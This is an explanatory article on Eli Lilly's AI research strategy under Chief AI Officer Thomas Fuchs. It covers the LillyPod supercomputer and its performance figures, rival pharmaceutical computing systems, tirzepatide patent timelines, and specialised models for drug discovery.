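# Eli Lilly's AI research strategy under Chief AI Officer Thomas Fuchs

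## Lilly, Thomas Fuchs and the January 2026 interview

Eli Lilly and Company is an Indianapolis drug manufacturer whose best-selling products are Mounjaro and Zepbound. Both are brand names for tirzepatide, an injected drug that treats type 2 diabetes and obesity. In October 2024, Lilly hired the machine-learning researcher Thomas Fuchs as its first Chief AI Officer.

Fuchs described the research side of his work in an interview published by the trade publication R&D World on 26 January 2026. In Buntz's *Lilly's Chief AI Officer on the NVIDIA alliance* (2026), Fuchs recalled that Lilly had about eight graphics processors for research when he arrived, then 100, and was now moving to a supercomputer with 1,016. Lilly calls the machine the most powerful in the drug industry, though Fuchs thought it "quite modest" beside the data centres that other industries are building. He said that a shortage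 of suitable data still holds the field back, that drug discovery needs specialised models as well as language models, and that laboratories must produce measurements on an industrial scale to supply them. Two weeks earlier, Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced a joint laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area to work on these problems. Fuchs also said that AI had already suggested new chemical fragments that improved a molecule. He was less hopeful about speeding up the later stages, and thought that nobody can accelerate a cancer trial because its pace depends on the biology.

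A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but developers now train and run most AI models on them because AI needs the same kind of arithmetic. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are foundation models, and others learn from protein sequences or chemical structures. A wet lab is for work with physical samples such as cells and compounds, and a dry lab is for computational work. Lilly hopes to connect the two in "agentic" laboratories, where AI software plans experiments and directs the instruments under human supervision.

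### From target to approved drug

The search for a drug usually starts with a target, the molecule in the body that the drug is meant to act on. Most targets are proteins. Tirzepatide has two targets, the receptors for two gut hormones that help control blood sugar and appetite. Researchers choose a target based on a hypothesis about the disease, and they may not discover a mistake until years later, when patients take the drug and don't improve.

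Scientists then test large collections of molecules against the target and look for a hit, a molecule that shows some activity. Hits tend to be weak, and many also act on proteins other than the target. A hit that seems worth improving becomes a lead, and chemists make and test many variants of it. They want a molecule that binds strongly to the target and also has good ADMET properties (how the body absorbs, distributes, metabolises and excretes it, and how toxic it is). Improving one property can worsen another. For example, a change that tightens binding can make a molecule insoluble or harmful to the liver. A molecule that meets all the requirements becomes a candidate and goes into the safety studies, largely in animals, that regulators require before human trials.

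Human trials follow in three phases:

| Phase | Who takes part | What it tests | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some dozens of people, often healthy volunteers | Safety and dose | Several months |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | First evidence that the drug works | Several months to two years |
| 3 | Hundreds to thousands of patients | Benefit and harm against a placebo or an existing treatment | One to four years |

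If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose review commonly takes most of a year. The whole path can take well over a decade and cost well over $2 billion on average, according to Fortune's *Why Big Pharma is teaming up with AI giants* (2025). Such averages usually include the money companies spend on drugs that fail. The industry's rule of thumb is that about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The largest share fail in Phase 2, because it is the first proper test of whether the company chose the right target.

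AI could therefore help a drug company in two ways. It could shorten the search for a candidate, though the trials would take as long as before. It could also raise the share of candidates that succeed in trials. If that share rose from one in ten to two in ten, a company would need to test an average of five candidates for each approval instead of ten, and would save the cost of testing the other five. A higher success rate would be worth more than a faster search, but it is much harder to demonstrate because the company must wait until the trials end.

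### Fuchs, Rau and the new post

Fuchs came to Lilly from hospital research. He holds a master's degree in technical mathematics from Graz Technical University and a doctorate in machine learning from ETH Zurich, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly appoints Thomas J. Fuchs as the company’s first chief AI officer* (2024). He worked at the California Institute of Technology, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and founded three companies. The best known is Paige, which develops AI for cancer diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system and medical school, he chaired the department for AI and human health and was a professor of computational pathology, the analysis of tissue images by computer. His record is therefore strongest in diagnosis, where a pathologist can check a model's analysis of an image, rather than in designing new molecules,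 which are slower and more expensive to test.

Fuchs became responsible for Eli Lilly's use of AI in drug discovery, clinical trials, manufacturing, commercial activities and internal functions on 21 October 2024. He defended this broad remit in a 2025 podcast from Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. He argued that a company that improved only discovery would hit a bottleneck in development, and one that improved both would hit the next in manufacturing. His teams' work ranges from toxicity prediction to currency forecasts. Lilly keeps a registry of its AI projects, which he says number many hundreds, and sends the riskier ones through legal, compliance and cybersecurity review.

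Much of the groundwork was in place before Fuchs arrived. Diogo Rau, Lilly's Chief Information and Digital Officer, joined in May 2021 after ten years at Apple, where he ran the technology behind its shops and online store. Eli Lilly's *Diogo Rau* lists information technology, cybersecurity and data science among his duties. Fuchs told Intercontinental Exchange that under Rau the company was already using language models in hundreds of places to improve office work, and that senior executives needed little persuading. Lilly had also begun a project with OpenAI in June 2024 to apply generative AI to drug-resistant infections, according to the business school IMD. This is consistent with the figure of eight GPUs, because a company can use language models widely by running them on a supplier's computers. Lilly had very little of the research hardware needed to train models on its own chemical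 and biological data. Fuchs also had to win over chemists, many of whom had worked in one way for years with great success. He described this as a task of building consensus and doing a good deal of explaining.

Fuchs appears to still hold the post. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare* identified him as Chief AI Officer at the opening of the supercomputer in February 2026, and Lilly does not seem to have announced a successor since. Artefact's *Thomas Fuchs*, a conference biography, also lists him as a senior vice president.

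### The money and the patents

Lilly can afford all this because of tirzepatide, which it sells as Mounjaro and Zepbound. The two products brought in $36.5 billion in 2025, or 56% of the company's $65.2 billion revenue, up from 37% a year earlier, according to figures in Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports fourth-quarter 2025 financial results and provides 2026 guidance* (2026). Their share rose to about 65% in the second quarter of 2026, when Mounjaro brought in $9.9 billion and Zepbound $4.9 billion of the $23.0 billion total (Eli Lilly, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $24.4 billion, 39% more than a year before, and Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026) again attributes the growth mainly to the same two products.

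Patents protect that income only for a limited time. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies file long before a drug goes on sale, so development uses up part of the term. US law can restore up to five years, but the extended patent can't run past 14 years after the drug's first approval. Mounjaro was approved in 2022, and Eli Lilly's annual report for 2025 accordingly lists its main US patent as expiring in 2036, followed by 2037 in the large European countries and 2040 in Japan. Other firms may then sell copies without repeating the costly trials, and Lilly warns in the report that a brand can lose much of its revenue "in a very short period of time". Protection could end sooner, because a generic manufacturer may challenge a drug's patents once the drug has been on the US market for four years, which Mounjaro reached in 2026. Some of Lilly's older products are nearer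 to expiry, including Trulicity, its previous diabetes injection, whose US patent runs out in 2027.

Rau told Fierce Biotech that Lilly wants "to escape the traditional pharma industry life cycle", by which he meant high peaks followed by troughs that can last for decades. He called it probably his greatest long-term concern. Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, has compared the business to crossing a pond on stepping stones, as Edgecliffe-Johnson reported in *How Dave Ricks keeps Lilly looking beyond its hit weight loss drugs* (2026). One great success pays for the research that leads to the next, if the next arrives in time. Ricks said that a company that misses a stone ends up merged into another, as the second half of its name. Lilly's earlier successes included Prozac, Cymbalta and Cialis.

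If a new drug takes ten years, a search that began when Fuchs joined would end in late 2034, and one that began on the new supercomputer in 2026 would end in 2036, the year the US patent on tirzepatide expires. AI-designed drugs can help offset the lost sales only if work on them starts almost immediately or development takes less than ten years. For the early 2030s, Lilly must rely mostly on molecules it already has in development or can buy from others. AI is therefore one of several hedges, and far from the most expensive. In April 2026, Edgecliffe-Johnson noted, Lilly agreed to pay up to $7 billion for Kelonia Therapeutics, which has an experimental treatment for a blood cancer. Lilly and Nvidia will together spend up to $1 billion over five years on their joint laboratory.

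Fuchs told Intercontinental Exchange that AI would not be generating drug candidates, validating them and moving them into development within two or three years, but would be within about ten, "maybe sooner, maybe later". He argued that Lilly in particular should want this because, if computers produced many promising molecules, the scarce skills would be running trials and making medicines in bulk, and Lilly believes it is very good at both. The argument is reasonable for a large manufacturer, but it applies equally to Lilly's large competitors.

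### What to build and what to buy

In the same podcast, Fuchs said his rule for dividing AI spending between in-house and outside models is to "buy what accelerates us and build what differentiates us." He said Lilly's data sometimes sets it apart, including decades of records on chemical reactions, toxicity and molecules, even those that failed. Models trained on these records are worth building in-house because no supplier could offer the same thing. Where an outside firm can do a job just as well, Fuchs prefers to work with it. Lilly also supports young companies through its Gateway Labs incubators, invests in some of them and occasionally acquires one.

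The rule is easy to apply to GPUs. Lilly buys them, and Fuchs told Fierce Biotech that it would not start making them, adding "for now" with a smile. The supercomputer is harder to classify. Lilly owns and runs it, as one would with something that sets the company apart, but any rival with enough money can order similar hardware from Nvidia, and some have. *Why Big Pharma is chasing the industry's most-powerful supercomputer* (Pecci, 2026) describes competing claims from Roche in March 2026 and Bristol Myers Squibb in July. By Fuchs's own test, the computer accelerates Lilly's work, while the data differentiate the company. TuneLab, which gives smaller companies access to models trained on Lilly's data, is even harder to classify, because Lilly is sharing some of what is supposed to distinguish it and asking for data in return.

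### Timeline

- October 2024: Lilly announced Fuchs's appointment on the 8th, and he started on the 21st.
- September 2025: Lilly launched TuneLab on the 9th, as announced in Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform* (2025).
- October 2025: Lilly said that it would build a supercomputer with Nvidia's chips.
- January 2026: Lilly and Nvidia announced their joint laboratory on the 12th, during the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference in San Francisco. The R&D World interview appeared on the 26th.
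- February 2026: Lilly opened the supercomputer, LillyPod, in Indianapolis. Assembly had taken four months, according to NVIDIA.
- March 2026: Roche announced an expanded Nvidia collaboration and a claim of its own to the industry's largest system of a certain kind, one that combines its own computers with rented ones.
- June 2026: The Irish Times, in *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026), reported on Lilly's AI work with small biotech companies. The investment analyst Kevin Gade commented that AI would have to serve a long apprenticeship under successful scientists if it was going to work.
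- July 2026: Bristol Myers Squibb said that its own expanded partnership with Nvidia would give it the most powerful Nvidia system under a single owner in the life sciences.
- October 2026: Lilly reported its third-quarter revenue of $24.4 billion on the 29th.

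## The computers: from eight GPUs to a supercomputer

In 2024 Nvidia's standard machine for AI work held eight GPUs, so the eight or so that Fuchs found at Lilly that year were probably a single machine. He gave the number from memory and counted only the GPUs that researchers had. The expansion to 100 GPUs was about a twelvefold increase, and LillyPod multiplied the total by another ten. In roughly 16 months Lilly's researchers went from one machine to 127, and the gain in speed was even larger if the first eight chips were of an older generation.

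Lilly has bought large computers since the 1950s, when it gave an entire floor to an IBM mainframe. In an Eli Lilly film, Rau says the company was the first commercial institution to adopt the Cray-2 supercomputer. Lilly bought its Cray-2 in 1989, and Rau told Fierce Biotech that a single GPU in LillyPod is "7 million times as powerful".

That ratio depends on the kind of arithmetic. A Cray-2 with four processors could do at most about 1.9 billion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. One of Lilly's GPUs can do 13.5 quadrillion operations per second, about 7 million times as many, but only on 4-bit numbers, which can distinguish at most 16 values. On 64-bit numbers, NVIDIA rates eight of these GPUs together at 10 trillion operations per second, so each is about 650 times as fast as the Cray. The larger ratio is somewhat relevant to AI models, because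 they tolerate low precision very well. The smaller one applies to rerunning a chemistry calculation from 1989 at its original precision.

### How LillyPod works

LillyPod is a DGX SuperPOD, a standard cluster design that Nvidia sells as a complete system. It is built from DGX B300 machines, each with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs and Intel CPUs that prepare the data and start the GPUs' work.

Each GPU has its own fast memory beside it, which it can read at about 8 terabytes per second. A model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) must be in that memory while the GPU works on them. If a model is too large for one GPU, or would take too long to train on one, engineers divide the work among many. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the examples. The GPUs must then average their corrections to the parameters before any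 of them can take the next step, so one slow connection delays the whole group.

For this reason the connections matter almost as much as the chips. Inside a machine, the eight GPUs exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink at a combined 14.4 terabytes per second. The machines exchange data with one another over Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet, at 1.6 terabytes per second each, a ninth of the speed. Engineers therefore try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data inside one machine. The GPUs, storage and related systems share a single high-speed network, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly partners with NVIDIA to build the industry's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2025). NVIDIA's *Now Live* reports that the network has nearly 5,000 connections and more than 1,000 pounds of fibre cable.

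Lilly's genomics team has 700 terabytes of data, more than twice what the GPUs' combined memory can hold, so the team has to store the data elsewhere and feed it to the GPUs in portions. Each of the 127 machines has 30.7 terabytes of drive space, for a total of about 3,900 terabytes, and a shared storage system can add more.

Many teams use LillyPod at once, so Lilly uses Nvidia's Mission Control software to assign their jobs to free GPUs. The software also monitors the hardware and helps jobs recover after a fault. In a large training run, a single broken chip can stop all the others. The usual remedy is to save the model's state at intervals and restart from the last saved copy.

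The standard design helps explain why assembly took only four months. Lilly also put the system in existing buildings and planned to cool it with the buildings' existing chilled water. Each machine draws 14.5 or 15.1 kilowatts at full load, depending on its power supply, so all 127 need a little under 2 megawatts, about the average use of 1,500 American homes. Network equipment, storage and cooling need additional power. In October 2025 Lilly wrote that the supercomputer "will run on 100% renewable electricity". By the launch in February 2026, this had become an aim for 2030.

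### The 9,000 petaflops

Nvidia and Lilly both advertise "more than 9,000 petaflops of AI performance". In its datasheet, NVIDIA (2025) rates one DGX B300 at 72 petaflops in the 8-bit format FP8, so 127 of them total 9,144 petaflops. A footnote adds that this rating assumes sparsity and that the dense rate is half as high.

Sparsity means here that at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip can skip multiplications by zero, which halves the computing time. Developers can sometimes force a finished model into this pattern with little loss of accuracy, but they seldom train models that way. LillyPod's realistic peak for training is therefore 4,572 petaflops, or about 4.6 exaflops. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood likewise lists 4.5 petaflops per GPU for dense FP8 and 9 with sparsity.

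The same hardware has many other peak rates:

| Number format | One machine, petaflops | LillyPod, petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (FP4), with sparsity | 144 | 18,288 |
| 4-bit (FP4), dense | 108 | 13,716 |
| 8-bit (FP8), with sparsity | 72 | 9,144 |
| 8-bit (FP8), dense | 36 | 4,572 |
| 16-bit, dense | 18 | 2,286 |
| 64-bit | 0.01 | 1.27 |

Lilly could have advertised 18,000 petaflops with equal justification. A petaflop figure means very little without a number format, because the fastest and slowest rates in the table differ by a factor of more than 14,000. LillyPod is poorly suited to some traditional chemistry work that needs fast 64-bit arithmetic, such as precise calculations of how electrons behave in a molecule.

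The memory figure is less certain. Nvidia gives "over 290 terabytes" for the whole system. This fits the 288 gigabytes per GPU reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300*, since 1,016 × 288 gigabytes is about 293 terabytes. An early datasheet from NVIDIA (2025) also listed 2.3 terabytes per machine, but by October 2025 the company had lowered this to 2.1 terabytes, which would give LillyPod about 267 terabytes. The difference is less than a tenth and will rarely matter in practice.

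### How long a training run takes

Developers estimate the work in a training run with a simple rule:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is one unit of the training data, such as a fragment of a word or one amino acid in a protein. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

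Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations. GPUs run below their peak rate because they wait for data and for one another, and 35% of the dense peak is a reasonable assumption for a large run. At that rate, LillyPod would do 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish training in about 37,500 seconds, or ten and a half hours.

The estimate assumes that no other job shares the machine, that nothing breaks, and that nearly all the arithmetic is in FP8. With 16-bit numbers, the run would take about 21 hours. The rule also applies only to models that use all their parameters for every token, and it leaves out the computation needed to compare distant parts of a long sequence, which can be considerable for DNA.

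On 100 of the same GPUs, the run would take over four days, and on eight it would take 55 days. At 55 days per attempt, a team gets six or seven attempts a year, far fewer than a team that gets its answer overnight. This is a severe limit in a field where most attempts fail. Fuchs told Buntz that "machine learning is the art of failing", and that after months of work a team often has a better understanding of the problem.

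Buntz (2026) reports in *Eli Lilly’s LillyPod supercomputer goes live with 1,016 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that genomics, peptide design, single-cell biology, imaging and manufacturing were all sharing LillyPod when it opened. Running finished models also takes computing time. Fuchs told Fierce Biotech that it takes hundreds of GPUs "to just find one antibody". If so, LillyPod can run only a few such searches at once.

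Lilly contrasts LillyPod with the wet lab, where even a productive team can test only about 2,000 molecular ideas per target in a year. Yue Wang Webster, who runs research informatics at Lilly, said at the launch that scientists can now test billions in the dry lab. Testing there means using a computer to predict what a molecule would do, whereas the wet lab makes the molecule and measures what it does. If chemists can still make only 2,000 molecules out of a billion, they pick one in 500,000, so the computer helps only if its predictions are good enough to rank the right ones near the top.

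### Language models without token limits

Lilly bought LillyPod mainly to train its own scientific models, but by June 2026 it was also running general language models for its staff. Buntz (2026) reported in *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change* that Fuchs had announced this on LinkedIn. The company had installed several large open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. One was Nvidia's new Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has about 550 billion parameters. Fuchs said that Lilly was the first company in its industry to run it on its own premises, and that employees could use the models with no token or budget limits.

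Lilly runs Nemotron in the 4-bit format FP4. At half a byte each, the model's 550 billion parameters take up 275 gigabytes, or somewhat more in practice because the format also stores scaling factors. At 16 bits they would take up 1,100 gigabytes. The 4-bit version fits easily into one eight-GPU machine with 2.1 terabytes of memory and leaves most of the space for the text the model is processing for its many users. The chips are also fastest in this format, and Fuchs called the result "blazingly fast".

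Unlimited use need not be expensive. NVIDIA cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Blackwell Ultra hardware can run DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, for $0.24 per million tokens. If 50,000 employees each used a million tokens every day, the 50 billion tokens would cost $12,000 a day, or about $4.4 million a year, which Lilly can easily afford. Lilly has removed the budget limit, but the size of the machine still limits use, because AI agents that work for hours without a person could use far more tokens, and every GPU used to answer questions is unavailable for training.

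Fuchs described the move as "controlling our own destiny". He thinks a private company shouldn't decide which AI research a drugmaker may do on patients' behalf. In the remarks that Buntz reported, he didn't name a company or a restriction. He may have meant the safeguards that AI companies build into commercial models to prevent their use for biological or chemical weapons, which can also block drug researchers' legitimate questions about toxins and viruses. He may equally have meant prices, usage caps or a supplier's freedom to withdraw a model.

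Running an open-weight model in-house deals with all of these, but it also makes Lilly responsible for preventing misuse that the supplier's safeguards would otherwise have caught. Lilly is still only partly independent, since Nvidia made both the model and the chips. It can keep using its copy indefinitely, but it depends on Nvidia or another developer to publish a better model.

Accuracy is a separate reason to run models in-house. Rau has argued that companies need AI that prioritises truth over user engagement. In *Lilly says it's building pharma's most powerful AI supercomputer with Nvidia*, Buntz (2025) interpreted the supercomputer partly as a hedge against public models that flatter their users and make mistakes. Running a model in-house doesn't by itself make it more accurate, so the benefit would have to come from Lilly's own training and testing. It is more plausible for the specialised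 models than for a general one like Nemotron.

### "Most powerful" in the drug industry

Lilly first claimed in October 2025 that it was building "the most powerful supercomputer owned and operated by a pharmaceutical company". A similar title was previously held by BioHive-2, which belongs to the Utah company Recursion and has 504 older H100 GPUs. LillyPod has twice as many GPUs, each about 2.25 times as fast in FP8, so it is about 4.5 times as fast as BioHive-2 at that precision.

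The result is quite different on the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. It uses Linpack, a test that solves a large set of equations to 64-bit accuracy. Kelleher reports in *Drug Discovery, STAT! NVIDIA, Recursion Speed Pharma R&D With AI Supercomputer* that BioHive-2 entered the list at number 35. Lilly had published no Linpack result when it announced LillyPod. Buntz expected LillyPod to rank among the more powerful commercial systems, but this seems unlikely because Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits from Blackwell Ultra to make room for AI arithmetic. LillyPod's 64-bit peak is therefore about 1.3 petaflops, compared with roughly 34 for BioHive-2. Even the slowest system on recent lists has managed more than 2. For AI, the relevant comparison is in FP8, and Lilly's claim was sound when the company made it.

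Roche challenged it less than three weeks after LillyPod opened. Roche (2026) announced that it had added 2,176 Blackwell GPUs on its own premises in the United States and Europe, for a total of more than 3,500 including those it rents in the cloud. Roche called this the greatest GPU footprint any drug company had announced. Even without the cloud, Roche has more than twice as many GPUs as Lilly. Roche does not specify the model, but the standard Blackwell data-centre chip has the same FP8 rating as Lilly's Blackwell Ultra. If Roche bought that one, the GPUs on its premises have about twice the computing power of Lilly's.

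However, Roche's GPUs are at several sites. Chips in different countries can't easily train one model together, because they would be idle most of the time while data crossed the ocean, but they are adequate for many smaller jobs. Lilly can use all 1,016 of its GPUs on one model, and Roche may or may not have a single site that large.

Bristol Myers Squibb then planned a second SuperPOD of its own. According to NVIDIA's *Bristol Myers Squibb Building Life Science Industry's Most Advanced AI Factory*, it will have eight cabinets, each with 72 GPUs from NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. The total is only 576 GPUs, but NVIDIA preliminarily rates each at 17.5 petaflops in dense FP8, almost four times as much as one of Lilly's.

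| System | GPUs | Peak in dense FP8, petaflops | Sites and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion, BioHive-2 | 504 | about 1,000 | One site, opened in 2024 |
| Lilly, LillyPod | 1,016 | about 4,600 | One site, opened in February 2026 |
| Roche, own GPUs only | 2,176 | about 9,800 if they are standard Blackwell chips | Several sites, announced in March 2026 |
| Bristol Myers Squibb, second SuperPOD | 576 | about 10,100 | Planned, announced in July 2026 |

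Nvidia supplies all four companies and has promoted each system with a superlative. Rory Kelleher, its business development director for life sciences, told PharmaVoice that the Bristol Myers Squibb system will be the most advanced in the industry by operations per second, and that other companies count GPUs or look at a single system. Lilly can still say that LillyPod, when it opened, was the most powerful single AI system any drug company was known to be running. On its website, Lilly makes the broader claim that LillyPod is "the most powerful supercomputer in the pharmaceutical industry", which is hard to defend since Roche's announcement.

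All of these systems are small compared with those of the leading AI companies. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that his company xAI was training its models on 230,000 GPUs at its first large site in Memphis, and that the first batch for a second site would be 550,000 Blackwell chips. The first site had about 226 times as many GPUs as LillyPod, and the planned batch was over 500 times as many. California's law on frontier AI covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. At the rate in the earlier example, LillyPod would need about two years to perform that many. Lilly could not compete with the large AI companies at building general language models, and it doesn't appear to be trying to. Its specialised models need much less computing, and a machine of this size is useful for them.

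### Owning and renting

Lilly could have rented the same chips from a cloud company. The announcements give no price for LillyPod, so this comparison uses assumed figures. If the system cost $80 million, lasts four years, and needs $4 million a year for electricity and staff, owning it costs $24 million a year. Renting 1,016 comparable GPUs around the clock, at an assumed $5 an hour each, would cost about $44.5 million a year. On these assumptions, owning is cheaper only if Lilly uses the machine more than about 54% of the time. Lower rental prices would raise that threshold.

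Large drug companies can probably keep such a machine busy. Bristol Myers Squibb has had a SuperPOD for about three years, and Erin Davis, a vice president there, said "We're saturated" when describing its present capacity. Lilly's decision to open the machine to all staff should also reduce idle time, although heavy use doesn't necessarily mean the work is valuable.

Owning the machine also makes it easier for scientists to experiment, because the company has already paid for it and another run costs little beyond the electricity. Scientists who rent computing time must justify the bill for each experiment, including the many that fail. Owning also lets Lilly keep its unpublished chemical data on its own premises, though cloud companies store sensitive data for many drugmakers and a private data centre isn't automatically safer.

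The main argument against owning the hardware is that it ages quickly. Five months after LillyPod opened, Bristol Myers Squibb chose a newer generation of hardware that should deliver more than twice LillyPod's FP8 rate with little more than half as many GPUs. Nvidia's standard three-year support for the DGX B300 would end around early 2029 for Lilly. Rau expects the medicines Lilly is working on now to show the benefits of AI "in the 2030s at the earliest", so Lilly will probably have replaced LillyPod before patients can buy a drug it helped to design.

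Some companies use arrangements in between. Roche combines its own machines with the cloud, which NVIDIA says lets its teams train very large models and do development work at sites around the world. NVIDIA's *Computational Science Accelerates Research Innovation at Bristol Myers Squibb* explains that the company's first SuperPOD is a dedicated system, but the data-centre company Equinix manages it. Lilly's choice makes sense for steady, heavy use, but it would still have to rent for an occasional run that needs 5,000 GPUs.

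When LillyPod opened, Buntz asked whether owning the hardware would give Lilly a lasting advantage or only early access to something competitors would eventually match, and Roche matched the hardware within weeks.

### How much of the world's computing serves health

Fuchs thinks the more important comparison is between computing for health and computing for everything else. He told Buntz in January 2026 that most computing goes to things that "don't improve the human condition", such as fine-tuning social media. If 10% of all computing went to better medicines and healthcare, he said, "we would be in a totally different place".

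Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the present share, but it is easy to see why he considers it small. The systems at Lilly, Roche and Recursion, plus the one Bristol Myers Squibb is planning, have about 5,600 GPUs in total, roughly 1% of the batch that Musk announced for a single site. This count leaves out universities, government laboratories, other drugmakers and the computing that biotech companies rent, as well as general AI models, which doctors and biologists use heavily though they weren't built for medicine. The true share is certainly higher than this count suggests, but it may still be far below 10%.

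It is less clear that more computing would produce proportionally better medicines. Fuchs says that a shortage of suitable data is holding the field back, and extra GPUs can't measure what a compound does in a living cell or search every possible compound. He told Buntz that there are more potential drug-like molecules than particles in the known universe. The usual estimates are lower for molecules, about 10⁶⁰, than for particles, about 10⁸⁰, but 10⁶⁰ is still far too many to search. If LillyPod needed only one operation to assess each molecule, it would take more than 10⁴¹ seconds to assess them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Even a computer a thousand times as large could not finish. Progress depends on models that can predict which molecules are worth testing, and these need good data at least as much as computing.

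If LillyPod cost about $80 million, as in the example above, that was roughly 0.1% of Lilly's revenue in 2025. Lilly could have bought a machine ten times as large if it had expected the extra GPUs to pay for themselves in new drugs. It may have wanted to learn on a smaller system first, which would be sensible for a company that had eight GPUs in 2024. But its caution suggests that health has so little of the world's computing partly because drug companies haven't yet found enough profitable uses for more, and not only because of social media.

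## The data and the specialised models

Fuchs's case for specialised models starts with where training data comes from. He told Intercontinental Exchange that AI captures language well because the human brain produces it. He puts its age at only about 100,000 years. Language has a regular structure and discrete units, and the internet supplies a vast amount of it. Skilled use of the hands took millions of years to evolve, and engineers find it much harder to reproduce in robots. The machinery of a single cell took billions of years, and he thinks it is too complex for human language even to describe. He concluded that language models "will never be able to solve that" and that drug companies need "dedicated models", each built for a particular kind of task.

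The models he listed for Buntz cover most of the path to a drug. They find hits and improve them, design small molecules and large ones such as antibodies, check targets, predict toxicity and help to plan trials. Newer projects include virtual cells, which predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Language models would mainly coordinate the specialised models.

The age of a biological system is weak evidence that AI can't model it. Evolution also produced DNA, which has four chemical letters, and proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. Both are discrete sequences, public databases hold enormous numbers of them, and AI has done very well at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Fuchs's argument is stronger for the living cell as a whole, where thousands of substances interact and their amounts change continuously. His best point is the shortage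 of data. Developers can collect text that people have already written, but somebody has to run an experiment to find out what a compound does to a cell.

### Data factories and the "tokenization of biology"

Fuchs described the present way of running in vitro experiments (on cells or molecules outside the body) as "artisanal". He wants "data factories", laboratories that would produce in vitro results in bulk, which he called "the tokenization of biology at scale".

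Tokenizing molecules is already routine. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which ethanol is CCO, and software splits the text into tokens. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models trained on up to 6 billion molecules in this form. The models first learned to predict hidden tokens, which required no laboratory measurements. They were then adapted to predict more than 400 properties, in some cases from only about 180 measured examples. Their tokenizer also records isotopes, electric charge and the arrangement of atoms in space, because a model can't learn from a feature that its tokens leave out.

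A cell has no equally natural written form. A common experiment measures how active each of some 20,000 genes is in a single cell. Developers can list the genes from most to least active and treat the list as a sentence, or sort the activity levels into bands and make each band a token. Both methods discard some of the measurement. Mahale (2026) reports in *This Week In Cheminformatics* that a new review of single-cell models examines tokenization among other design choices. The experiment also usually destroys the cell, so scientists can't measure the same cell before and after giving it a drug. They have to compare different cells and hope these were similar to begin with.

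Fuchs probably used the phrase more loosely, to mean measuring biology in standard units and large quantities. The standard units may matter as much as the quantities. Two laboratories measuring the same compound can easily get results that differ by a factor of two or three, and a model trained on both sets will partly learn the difference between the laboratories. A single factory with a fixed protocol would largely avoid this. But it would also favour the experiments that are easiest to automate, which are mostly done on cells in dishes, and many compounds that work in a dish fail in patients.

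### What failed experiments add

Lilly already has a large source of data in its records of failed experiments. Fuchs told Fierce Biotech that nobody can train an artificial scientist on the scientific literature alone, "because that would only be the experiments that were successful". In the podcast on which Emerj's *Scaling Scientific R&D with AI Supercomputing Infrastructure* is based, he said that Lilly had millions of molecules that failed for every one that worked. Lilly wants its models to learn from the "millions of molecules that didn't succeed".

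Suppose, for example, that chemists attach a certain chemical group to 100 molecules, and 95 of them damage liver cells. If the chemists publish only the five safe ones, a model trained on the literature will predict that the group is harmless. A model trained on all 100 will predict that it is harmful 95% of the time.

Fuchs overstated the point somewhat. Medicinal chemistry papers often report the weaker variants of a molecule alongside the best one, and the public database PubChem holds many inactive results. But companies publish much less about the toxicity and absorption problems that end projects, and drug designers most need to predict those failures.

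Records of old failures also need a lot of cleaning. A compound may be recorded as inactive because it didn't dissolve or because an instrument was faulty, and a company may drop a good molecule for commercial reasons. The records reflect the kinds of chemistry that Lilly's scientists preferred, so a model trained on them will be less reliable on other kinds. Fuchs told Intercontinental Exchange that language models start to fail when they are "out of their normal distribution", and the same is true of specialised models.

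### How the three types of model work

NVIDIA names three types of model that Lilly planned to train on LillyPod: protein diffusion models, graph neural networks for small molecules, and genomics foundation models. NVIDIA doesn't describe Lilly's own versions, but each type has a standard form.

A **protein diffusion model** designs new proteins, such as antibodies. Developers train it on the three-dimensional structures of known proteins. They take the positions of the atoms in a real protein, x₀, and mix in random noise, ε:

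xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 to 0 as the step t increases, so the structure is intact at the start and pure noise at the end. The model receives the noisy positions and the step number and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and the real ε.

To design a protein, researchers start with pure noise and use the model to remove a little at a time, often over dozens or hundreds of steps. They also give the model the target's structure, which steers the result towards a shape that fits against it. In many systems the output is only the protein's backbone. Another model then proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor checks whether it would. Researchers may generate thousands of designs this way and make only the most promising, which helps explain why Fuchs needs hundreds of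 GPUs to find one antibody.

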